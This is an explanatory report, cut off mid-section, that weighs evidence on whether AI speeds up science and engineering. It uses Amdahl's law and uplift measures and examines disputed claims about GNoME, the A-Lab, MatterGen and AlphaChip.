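# How reliable is the evidence that AI accelerates scientific research and engineering?

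## What it means for AI to accelerate research, and how that could be shown

Scientists and engineers now use artificial intelligence (AI) language models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to help them read papers, write code and draft manuscripts, and specialised models to predict the shapes of proteins or propose new crystals. Some of the people who build these systems expect them to speed up science greatly. Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein model AlphaFold, has likened that work to packing a billion years of doctoral research into one year. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Blekhman quotes both men in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* and doubts that gains near this scale will come soon.

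AI accelerates research when it helps people reach the same scientific or engineering result in less time than it would have taken without AI. Measuring this requires a comparison with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the AI, which nobody observes. Comparing a laboratory before and after it adopted AI is a poor substitute, because other things change too. Blekhman gives the example of Capable, a start-up that announced it could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The company had also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and put veterinarians on standby, and Blekhman credits the speed to those measures. A fair test of the AI's contribution would give human chemists the same facility and veterinary support.

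### Steps, projects and fields

"AI sped up research" can mean that AI made one step faster, such as cleaning a dataset in an hour instead of a week. It can also mean that a whole project, from question to usable answer, took less time, or that an entire field progresses faster, so that treatments or materials arrive earlier. People often use evidence about steps to support claims about fields. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of scientists who use OpenAI's ChatGPT, reports that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field. Respondents' most common reason was faster completion of research tasks. Liao and colleagues warn that such gains may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks, meaning steps that AI does not speed up and that limit the pace of the whole process.

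One experiment found a gain in an early step of research but not in finished projects. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists access to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical studies than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a social-science paper, so a gain may yet appear.

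### Amdahl's law

How much a faster step shortens a project depends heavily on how long the step took to begin with. Gene Amdahl worked out the arithmetic in 1967 for computers with many processors, and it applies to any job whose steps follow one another. Let *p* be the share of the project's time that AI affects, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up that share. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − *p* and the affected part now takes *p*/*s*. The speed-up of the whole, *S*, is the old time divided by the new:

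$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose that AI makes 30% of a project ten times faster. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of its original time, so a ten-month project takes 7.3 months and the overall speedup, *S*, is about 1.37. Speeding up the same part further hardly helps. Even if that part took no time, *S* would reach only 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the project that AI speeds up, which here gives 1.43. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same limit to AI agents whose work has to wait for human thought.

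Real projects have many steps, and AI may lengthen some of them. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general form, in which each step has its own share of the original time, *w*, and its own speed-up, *s*:

$$S = \frac{1}{w_1/s_1 + w_2/s_2 + \dots}$$

Suppose that, in the same project, someone now has to check the AI's work, so a checking step that took 20% of the time takes twice as long (*s* = 0.5). The remaining half of the project is unchanged, so the new duration is 0.03 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.93 of the original, and the speed-up falls from 1.37 to 1.08. Something like this may be happening. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. They also reported spending substantial time verifying its output, and a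 growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Blekhman argues that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a biomedical project's timeline, making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The 5% is illustrative, but Blekhman also lists specific slow steps. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and breeding mice with the right genes adds many months. Anthropic, an AI company, partly agrees. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* describes faster early-stage work as one component of speeding up drug development, and says that many of the other obstacles have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific capability.

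Amdahl's law applies when a project's steps stay the same, but they can change. A better researcher, human or AI, might choose experiments so well that the team needs fewer. A contributor to the forum thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts this but maintains that the slowest step can still hold back the whole project.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds an economic model that allows some of this compensation. In the model, the rate of progress depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, represented by a parameter θ that is always below zero. As θ goes to minus infinity, no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another, and Jones's formula becomes Amdahl's law with cost in place of time. At θ = −1, plentiful results from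 the AI's tasks partly make up for scarce results elsewhere, so the same 30% share and tenfold advantage raise the rate of progress by a factor of 1.58 instead of 1.37. This difference comes entirely from the assumed strength of the bottlenecks, which no test of the AI alone could check.

The share of tasks matters at least as much. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), of which Jones is a lead author, estimates that current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI took over every non-physical step, the increase would be as much as 15- or 16-fold. Anthropic presents both as scenarios, not forecasts. By Amdahl's law alone, a fifteenfold speed-up would require AI to remove at least 93% of a project's time.

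### Measuring uplift

People also change what they work on when a tool makes some tasks faster. This makes it harder to measure uplift, which is how many times more work a person gets done in a given time with AI than without it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the same work now takes six hours, an uplift of 1.33. But the engineer now fills the day with four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on the new mix of tasks is 1.5.

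METR argues that the uplift in value lies between the uplift on the old tasks and the uplift on the new ones. In a more extreme example, a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one. The uplift is then 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, and the uplift in value is 2.24 under METR's assumptions about what the work is worth. A company that measures only the tasks its staff now choose to do will correctly find an uplift of 3 on those tasks, but this is higher than the uplift in value.

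### Four questions about a result

A single AI result can support a forecast of faster progress only if it is real, is new, beats a strong baseline, and shortens the path to a useful outcome.

Some results are not real but come from measurement mistakes. A pervasive one in machine learning is data leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training and inflates its score. Political scientists once claimed to predict the onset of civil war with well over 90% accuracy, but AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* reports that leakage explained the figure.

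Novelty matters because rediscovering a known result doesn't save researchers time. Judging whether a result is new requires people who know the earlier literature well. In one dispute, critics said chemists already knew some of the 41 materials that a robotic laboratory made in 2023.

A baseline is the existing method or human team that researchers compare an AI method with. For a new weather model, it might be the forecasts that meteorologists already issue. A weak baseline makes almost any method look good. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *Could AI slow science?* that researchers often compare AI tools with inappropriate baselines, which makes the tools seem better than older methods. A strong baseline is the best available alternative, given comparable data, computing power and expert effort.

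Usefulness is usually the hardest to establish because the desired result is slow and expensive to observe. Researchers instead use a proxy metric, an easily computed quantity that stands in for that result. For instance, a computed score for how tightly a molecule should bind to a protein stands in for whether the eventual drug helps patients. Laboratory tests measure something a little closer to the desired result. The hit rate is the share of AI-proposed candidates that pass a stated experimental test, so if a laboratory makes 50 proposed molecules and 5 of them bind, the hit rate is 10%.

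A hit rate also needs a counterfactual. A commenter on Blekhman's essay suggests running two or three of the AI's lower-ranked candidates through the same screen as its top-ranked ones. If the top-ranked candidates do no better, the AI's ranking has added nothing to the experiment.

Research output, such as papers or code, also differs from outcome, the knowledge or working product that results. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI. All of them count as output, but because their methods were flawed, none led to a clinically useful tool.

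### What each kind of evidence can show

The weakest evidence is an announcement by the developer. It can establish that a system exists and give outsiders something to check, but the comparison behind it is often a guess. FutureHouse, a nonprofit AI laboratory, claims that its system Kosmos does the equivalent of six months of research in a day, but Blekhman notes that this figure rests on estimates from early users. Users are poor judges of such effects; in METR's early-2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). Even an accurate announcement may cover only one step of a project. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, reported a speed-up of up to 50 times in one selected workflow, but Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, points out that such figures do not show that the time to deliver a chip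 falls by as much.

A benchmark score, meaning a system's result on a fixed set of test problems, is better evidence because anyone can compare two systems on the same terms. It is evidence that a system can do one step of the research, but not that this step was slowing anyone down. Leakage may also inflate the score if the answers were already on the internet. Blind tests mostly remove that risk, since the organisers withhold answers that no entrant could have seen, sometimes because the experiments have only just finished. A well-run blind test is among the best ways to check whether a predictive ability is real, but it doesn't show whether anyone finishes a project sooner.

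Independent replication, in which people with no stake in the result repeat the work, can show that a finding holds outside the laboratory that announced it. AI Snake Oil says this should be fairly easy for machine-learning studies that only analyse data, since others can in principle download the code and run it. But if the code has data leakage, rerunning it on the same data will give the same inflated score, so a replication is much more informative if it uses new data or includes a review of the code. Replication also does not measure how much time AI saved.

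The best evidence that AI accelerates research comes from randomised trials. Participants are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and the group without it shows how fast the work would have gone otherwise. A trial can show that AI caused a change in speed for the people, tasks and period studied. It is much weaker evidence about other people or later tools, and the result can be biased by who volunteers. In a recent experiment by METR (2026), a growing number of software developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks their absence probably biased its estimate of the speed-up downwards.

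Field-level data, such as counts of papers or trends in crop yields, come closest to testing the broadest claim, that AI has already accelerated a whole field, but they are the weakest evidence of cause. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* discusses a large study in which scientists who use AI write more papers and win promotion sooner. These are associations, and ambitious scientists may have taken up AI first. The measures are also imperfect. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a citation-based index of "disruptive" research that does not count AlphaFold as disruptive. Randomised trials are stronger evidence of cause but narrower in scope, so anyone making the broadest claim needs both kinds of evidence.

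### Why forecasters care

The question matters particularly to forecasters of AI progress because AI R&D, the research and engineering that improves AI systems, is itself research. If AI shortens that work, better AI arrives sooner and may shorten the next round further, which forecasters call recursive self-improvement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the basis for this finding. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on bottlenecks. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*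 (2025) describes interviews in which five researchers at leading AI companies imagined 900 times as much cognitive labour going into their field. The main conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms could reduce the computing power those experiments need by enough for progress to keep accelerating anyway.

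## Predicted and robot-made crystals: were the materials new?

Batteries, computer chips and magnets depend on inorganic crystals, solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Chemists find new ones slowly, mostly by altering known compounds or trying combinations of elements. In November 2023, *Nature* published two papers on using AI to find and make new crystals faster. In one, Google DeepMind reported that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. In the other, a team at Berkeley reported that the A-Lab, a laboratory run by robots and AI, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

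Chemists have disputed both results ever since, and Microsoft's crystal generator MatterGen later faced similar disputes. The disputes are mostly about whether the materials were new, and they depend on how chemists predict crystals and identify what they have made.

### How chemists judge that a crystal is stable

Chemists call a compound stable when no mixture of other substances made from the same atoms has a lower energy. They estimate these energies, relative to the pure elements, with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation that normally describes a crystal at absolute zero. Plotting the energies against composition and joining the lowest points gives a boundary called the convex hull. Compounds on the hull are stable. A compound's height above the hull is the energy it could release by breaking down.

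Suppose that elements A and B form a known compound AB with an energy of −100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, and someone proposes A₃B. The same four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, which together average −50 meV per atom. If the calculated energy of A₃B is −40 meV, its height above the hull is

$$-40 - (-50) = +10 \text{ meV per atom}$$

and A₃B should break down into AB and A. At −60 meV it would lie 10 meV below the old hull, and would join the hull as a competitor for later proposals to beat.

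Whether a compound is predicted to be stable therefore depends on which competing compounds the database contains and how accurate their energies are. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up their candidate compounds in three large databases of such calculations. Of 31 that appeared in more than one database, 14 lay below the hull in one and above it in another.

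DFT also needs a definite atom in every position, whereas in real crystals chemically similar atoms often share positions at random. Chemists call this disorder. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, about half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of crystals that people have measured, have some disorder. At 0 K the arrangement with the lowest energy wins, and that is usually an ordered one. In a hot furnace the free energy *F* = *E* − *TS* decides, where *E* is the energy, *T* the temperature and *S* the entropy, which grows with the number of ways the atoms can be arranged. If a fraction *x* of the positions holds one element and the rest hold another, random mixing gives an entropy per position of

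$$S = -k\,[x \ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)]$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Take Mg₃NiO₄, which has one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. At 1,000 °C, fully random mixing of the two metals contributes 62 meV per metal atom to the term *TS*, or 31 meV per atom once the oxygen is counted. An ordered version wins at that temperature only if its energy is lower than the disordered version's by more than this. Calculations at 0 K leave the entropy term out, so they favour ordered crystals that may never form in the furnace.

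### Identifying a crystal with X-rays

To find out what they have made, chemists usually grind the sample to a powder and shine X-rays on it. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart reflect X-rays of wavelength *λ* strongly only at angles *θ* that satisfy Bragg's law, *λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*, because the reflected waves cancel at other angles. This produces a row of peaks whose positions give the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit and whose heights depend on which atoms are where. In Rietveld refinement, software calculates the whole pattern that a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts the structure to match the measured pattern as closely as possible.

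Different structures can produce the same pattern, so a good match is not proof. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone claiming a new material must also show that known compounds explain the pattern less well. These compounds include leftover ingredients, simpler compounds of the same elements and disordered versions of the target. If the new material differs from a known one only in how its atoms are ordered, chemists should look for the extra peaks that ordering often produces.

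### GNoME's 385,000 stable crystals

GNoME proposes crystals, estimates their energies with a neural network and checks the promising ones with DFT. Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind used it to find 2.2 million structures below the existing convex hull. Some of these structures were unstable relative to others, so only about 385,000 remained stable once the team added them to the hull.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, drew ten of GNoME's stable entries at random and traced every one to a known structure in the ICSD. GNoME's version usually had lower symmetry, because it put similar elements in separate positions. One example is Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Hafnium and zirconium are almost identical chemically, and niobium would probably mix with them too. If all three share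 positions, the structure is that of Zr₄Ir₂N, which chemists described in 1967.

Ten entries are a small sample. If a quarter of the list consisted of new structure types, ten random draws would still miss all of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). So the test makes it likely that most of the list follows known structures, but there could still be tens of thousands of exceptions. A compound with a known structure type can also be new, since chemists count a new combination of elements in an old structure as a new compound. However, many of GNoME's entries would differ from ordinary mixtures only if atoms of nearly identical elements occupied separate sets of positions.

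Cheetham and Seshadri also checked the entire list, which is stronger evidence that this problem is widespread. They counted the crystals in each space group, one of the 230 possible sets of symmetries a crystal's pattern can have. The two most common space groups in the ICSD, Pnma and P2₁/c, each account for about 8% of known crystals but only 1.6% and 0.7% of GNoME's stable list. GNoME's four most common space groups account for more than a third of its list, and all four lack inversion symmetry, meaning the pattern changes if every atom moves to the opposite side of a central point. Only one of the 24 most common groups in the ICSD lacks it. Cheetham and Seshadri attribute the mismatch mainly to artificial ordering, which lowers a crystal's symmetry.

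Other entries may be stable but are of little use. The list includes 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which brings the total to about 11% of the list. Cheetham and Seshadri found GNoME's overall compositions credible and expect the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, though they had yet to find any.

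In December 2025, *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, in the chemistry magazine C&EN, reported calls for the retraction of the GNoME paper. Using a method they had developed to compare crystals by their geometry, Vitaliy Kurlin and colleagues at the University of Liverpool found that more than 10% of GNoME's stable crystals may be near-duplicates of existing ones. They also found exact duplicates within GNoME's own database: 1,224 pairs, 43 triplets and one set of four. These suggest careless checking but barely affect the total, since deleting the surplus copies would remove only 1,313 entries, about 0.3% of the stable list. The near-duplicates matter more, but Kurlin's description of them includes crystals that differ from a known one by an atom or two, some of which would be new compositions.

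Experimental databases contain many repeats too, often for good reasons. *SWORD* (2026), a method that labels crystals by their symmetry and atomic positions, classes 46.2% of the ICSD entries it processed as duplicates. *Duplicate dilemma*, a response to the C&EN article by Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, gives the example of ROY, an organic compound with more than 90 structure determinations in one database. Unlike a duplicate prediction, which only inflates the count, a repeat measurement adds evidence about a real crystal.

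After Cheetham and Seshadri's article, a DeepMind spokesperson told The Register that the company stood by "all claims" in the GNoME paper, Silicon Republic reports. The best evidence in GNoME's favour is that other laboratories had independently made 736 of its stable structures, according to Merchant and colleagues. This shows that the method can identify real compounds, but not that it accelerates research, because the chemists who made those compounds did so without GNoME's help. Nor is 736 out of 385,000 a success rate, since nobody has tried to make most of the others.

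### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Making even a small part of such a list by hand would take years, and the A-Lab's builders wanted to automate the work. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. Every target lay on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. The Materials Project marked them all as "theoretical", meaning it had no matching ICSD entry for them.

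For each target, machine-learning models trained on more than 33,000 published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan. A neural network then identified the compounds in the scan, and another program checked the result by Rietveld refinement. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm used the reactions already observed to suggest a better recipe. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days. The original paper claimed success for 41 of 58 targets.

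Leeman and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, went through the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. Their detailed count covers 36 samples in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the product, including two that the A-Lab's staff had finished by hand. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Samples (of 36) | Example |
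|---|---:|---|
| The fit to the X-ray pattern is very poor | 18 | KMn₃O₆: the fit misses major peaks that a known potassium manganese oxide would explain |
| The fitted structure is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄: predicted as ordered, fitted as disordered |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆: known with magnesium and nickel mixed |
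| The ICSD already lists the compound | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ |

The counts add up to more than 36 because many samples had several problems.

Mg₃NiO₄ is one of the two samples that needed human help, and it illustrates the critics' reasoning well. The Materials Project predicted a crystal in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions. But magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of rock salt, and chemists have known for years that the two can mix in any proportion, forming what they call a solid solution. By Vegard's law, the lattice parameter *a* of such a mixture, the edge length of its repeating cube, changes in proportion to its composition:

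$$a = (1-x)\,a_{\text{MgO}} + x\,a_{\text{NiO}}$$

Here *x* is the nickel share of the metal atoms. The lattice parameter is 4.214 Å for magnesium oxide, 4.1718 Å for nickel oxide and 4.20311 Å for the A-Lab's sample (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre), so

$$x = \frac{4.214 - 4.20311}{4.214 - 4.1718} = \frac{0.01089}{0.0422} \approx 0.26$$

Nickel makes up one in four of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄, a fraction of 0.25. The sample's unit cell is therefore almost exactly the size expected for a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide.

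This alone doesn't rule out ordering, since an ordered crystal with the same composition might be nearly the same size. The A-Lab's X-ray pattern gives stronger evidence against ordering because it has no peak near 21.1°. A peak would appear there if the two metals sat in separate positions, but the reflections at that angle cancel when the metals mix at random. The structure file that the A-Lab team supplied also has the metals mixed. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the sample belongs to a well-studied family of catalysts, but add that another route might still produce the ordered crystal.

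X-ray data cannot always show whether a new material was made. Another target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, differs from a known compound only in the ordering of tin and antimony. These elements scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two compounds have nearly identical diffraction patterns. Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's data with the known compound plus some tin oxide, and preferred that explanation because it requires no new material.

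### The correction, and what remains in dispute

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that their claims of novelty were open to misinterpretation, and that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, upholding 36 and judging four inconclusive, and reviewers for *Nature* assessed the new analysis. The official result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. The article's title no longer includes the word "novel", but a summary line on the corrected article still credits the A-Lab with "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets".

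These 36 differ from the 36 samples in the critics' table because the corrected count includes some samples in which the target made up less than half of the product and leaves out the two that staff finished by hand.

Both sides now accept that the A-Lab often made disordered versions of its targets, but they disagree about whether that is a success. Szymanski and colleagues count a sample as a success if it has the target's overall composition and the same basic structure, arguing that the databases list every compound as ordered, even those that form with some disorder. Leeman and colleagues regard the disordered version as a different material, and usually a known one. The corrected paper still lists Mg₃NiO₄ as a further success after extra grinding and heating, but the critics still have good reason to call it a known mixture.

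They also disagree about how many samples contain the target at all. Leeman and colleagues think that half the fits they examined were too poor to identify anything. Szymanski and colleagues reply that, in each of their 36 successes, no satisfactory fit is possible without the target. Better measurements on purer samples could resolve some of these cases.

The critics have largely won the argument over novelty. The corrected paper acknowledges that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of the targets, and its authors no longer claim that the materials were new to science. But they have not accepted Leeman and colleagues' claim that none of the materials was new.

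The A-Lab's robots clearly worked fast, and running 21 recipes a day with little human help could be valuable. The corrected paper still concludes that such laboratories can "markedly accelerate the pace of materials research". But no human team worked on the same targets for comparison, and chemists spend much of their time on careful identification, which the A-Lab's software got wrong. Researchers have measured more directly in chemistry whether self-driving laboratories save time overall.

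### MatterGen and the tantalum chromium oxide

Unlike GNoME, Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model, the kind of AI that many image generators use. It can generate crystals intended to have particular properties, such as being especially hard to compress. In January 2025 its developers, Zeni and colleagues, reported in *Nature* that they had made one of its suggestions, TaCr₂O₆. They noted that the sample was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing positions.

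Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the sample had the same structure as a compound with equal parts tantalum and chromium, which chemists first reported in 1971. That compound was in the reference set the MatterGen team used to check for novelty, and the training data also contained three versions of it with the metals artificially ordered. The match was easy to miss partly because the two published structures look different until one is rotated by 90 degrees.

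Juelsholt also refitted the published X-ray data. Zeni and colleagues had reported that a third of the metal atoms were tantalum, as MatterGen had proposed. Juelsholt obtained 43%, which is closer to the known compound's 50%. The original fit had set the atoms' thermal vibration to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimate of which atoms sit where. Juelsholt's fit matches the data better, but it needed a correction that depends on instrument details Zeni and colleagues had not described. Juelsholt accepts that 43% may also be wrong and suggests measuring the sample again.

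Whether MatterGen's proposed material was new depends on what counts as new. Nobody had reported its exact ratio of tantalum to chromium, but chemists have studied this series of mixtures since the 1970s, and it contains endless unreported ratios. Juelsholt argues that a new ratio matters only if it lies in an unexamined region or improves a useful property. This one lies in a region already examined, and the developers measured its resistance to compression at 169 gigapascals, below the known compound's 181.

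This criticism concerns one compound and doesn't extend to everything MatterGen has produced. Juelsholt could not match any of its other public predictions to a known compound, except for some iron oxides that are probably ordered versions of disordered crystals. Zeni and colleagues had warned in their paper about disorder, and Juelsholt did not contact them before publishing. The example still matters because it was the only predicted compound that the developers made in the laboratory to show that the system worked.

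### Do generative models beat simpler methods?

Chemists can also propose new crystals without AI, by replacing one element in a known compound with a similar one. *Establishing Baselines for Generative Discovery of Inorganic Crystals* (2025), by A-Lab team members Nathan Szymanski and Christopher Bartel, used an automated version of this method, ion exchange, as a baseline for generative models. Ion exchange was better at producing crystals that were new and, according to calculations, stable, though many closely resembled known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks. AI helped more clearly with filtering candidates than with generating them, since filtering with machine-learning models that estimate energy improved the results of every method, including ion exchange.

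New frameworks are rare, and generative models can still miss them. In *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) grew crystals of GdNiSn₄ in the laboratory and discovered a new structure type, in which two familiar building blocks are stacked alternately. They then tested whether MatterGen or another model, DiffCSP++, could find it. Neither did in the attempts allowed, even though DiffCSP++ was given the correct symmetry. The team argues that a model should be able to derive the structure because its building blocks are familiar. However, this is a single hard case, with more atoms in its repeating unit than the models' usual training sets allow. Two of the researchers, Scott Lee and Leslie Schoop, also worked on the critique of the A-Lab.

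Their work also exposed an error in the Materials Project, a database that such models learn from. Chemists had previously assigned the wrong structure to a sister compound, LuNiSn₄, and the database now lists several related compounds with the same incorrect structure.

Developers could at least check more systematically whether a generated crystal is just a training crystal with different elements substituted. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) proposes looking for training crystals that have the same arrangement as the generated one, ignoring which elements they contain. Software then substitutes the generated crystal's elements into those matches and recalculates the structure to see whether the result is the same crystal.

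These comparisons are all computational. Di Gianluca and colleagues, physicists and materials scientists at the University of Florida, tried in the laboratory to make 34 compounds that the databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, then heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week. Eight of the 34 formed either the predicted structure or another ordered structure from the databases. A later, more thorough literature search showed that three of those eight were already known. Three of the 34 (9%) met the strictest standard for novelty, an ordered compound at a composition that nobody had reported.

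Disorder was again a leading cause of failure. Ten samples formed disordered relatives of the predicted crystal, although X-rays could not rule out the ordered version for three of them. Eleven others separated into several substances. Some of the 26 failed compounds might form by another method, since arc melting suits some compounds better than others. The test covered three general databases that rely on DFT, not GNoME's list, so its success rate may not apply to GNoME.

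Results elsewhere vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all with previously unreported compositions. That team used no generative AI and searched a single chemical family that it understood well, and many of its compounds lay far below the hull. Another group, working on sulphides and selenides, made none of the 15 compounds it attempted. A 2025 project by Prein and colleagues made seven of 16 targets, but six of the seven had already been reported. A hit rate for predicted crystals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the targets were chosen and what counted as success.

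The Florida team thinks better screening could have avoided most of its failures. Eleven of its 34 candidates lay below the hull in one of the databases, passed a computational check that their atoms would stay in place when disturbed, and had less than a 20% chance of disorder according to a machine-learning model. All eight compounds that formed were among those 11. Applying these criteria from the start would have produced the same eight compounds in about a third of the attempts, which would be an acceleration. But the team derived the criteria from the same 34 results, so only a test on new candidates can show whether they really reduce the number of attempts needed.

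## Chip layout: was the AI compared with the best alternative?

A chip layout can be useful without being new, but it must be better than the layout engineers would otherwise have used, or quicker to produce. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their AI could lay out blocks of a chip in under six hours, and that the results matched or beat layouts that take human experts months. Google later named the method AlphaChip and has used its layouts in several generations of its AI processors. Chip-design researchers still dispute whether older software would have done the job at least as well.

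### How AlphaChip places macros

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. A block can hold millions of tiny logic gates, called standard cells, and up to several hundred much larger components, called macros, which are mostly memory. A netlist records which components the wires must connect. Engineers decide where the macros go, a step called macro placement. Software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) says that human designers repeat this process for months, partly because commercial software can take 72 hours to evaluate one attempt.

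Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The program places one macro at a time. Before each move, it receives the netlist, the size and type of each component, the layout so far and the macro to place next. It then chooses a cell for that macro on a grid of up to 128 by 128 cells. A neural network called the policy network assigns a probability to every cell, and a mask removes cells that would break a hard limit, such as one on density. The team took the policy network's first layers from another network, which they had trained on 10,000 layouts to predict a layout's quality.

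After the last macro, a simpler algorithm treats the wires as springs and lets them pull clusters of standard cells into position. Every move up to then has earned a reward of zero. The program now receives its only reward for the whole layout:

$$R = -\text{wirelength} - \lambda \times \text{congestion} - \gamma \times \text{density}$$

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring will be, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The team set their weights, *λ* and *γ*, to 0.01 each. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-reward choices more likely, and the program starts another layout.

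The reward with its sign reversed is the proxy cost. It is quick to compute because it estimates the wiring without routing it. The usual estimate for a set of connected points is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them:

$$(\max x - \min x) + (\max y - \min y)$$

For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), this gives 3 + 4 = 7.

Customers care about a chip's speed, power use and size, and the proxy cost measures none of these directly. Speed is the hardest to predict. Each signal has to arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock, and engineers record how late the slowest signal is (worst negative slack) and how late all the late signals are in total (total negative slack). A few paths often determine both figures, so one badly placed long wire can ruin the timing of a layout whose total wirelength is excellent.

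### Google's comparison in 2021

Mirhoseini and colleagues trained the network on 20 blocks of Google's AI processor, the TPU, for 48 hours, then fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each of five other TPU blocks. They compared its layouts with those of human engineers using a commercial tool, and with those of RePlAce, a free academic program. For a fair comparison, they completed every layout with commercial software before measuring the result.

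On all five blocks, the slowest signal in AlphaChip's layout was less late than the slowest signal in the human layout. AlphaChip's total delay was smaller on only two blocks, and on one block it was 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the engineers' layout. AlphaChip used less power on three blocks and less wire on three. "Superior or comparable" to human layouts is a reasonable summary of most of these figures, but it is generous for total delay.

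The most detailed criticism comes from Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) objects that five blocks are too few for measures as noisy as timing, and that nobody knows how skilled the human designers were or how hard they tried. RePlAce was designed to place millions of separate cells, but Google gave it cells already grouped into clusters. Goldie and Mirhoseini reply that they had checked RePlAce's settings with one of its developers, Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego (UCSD).

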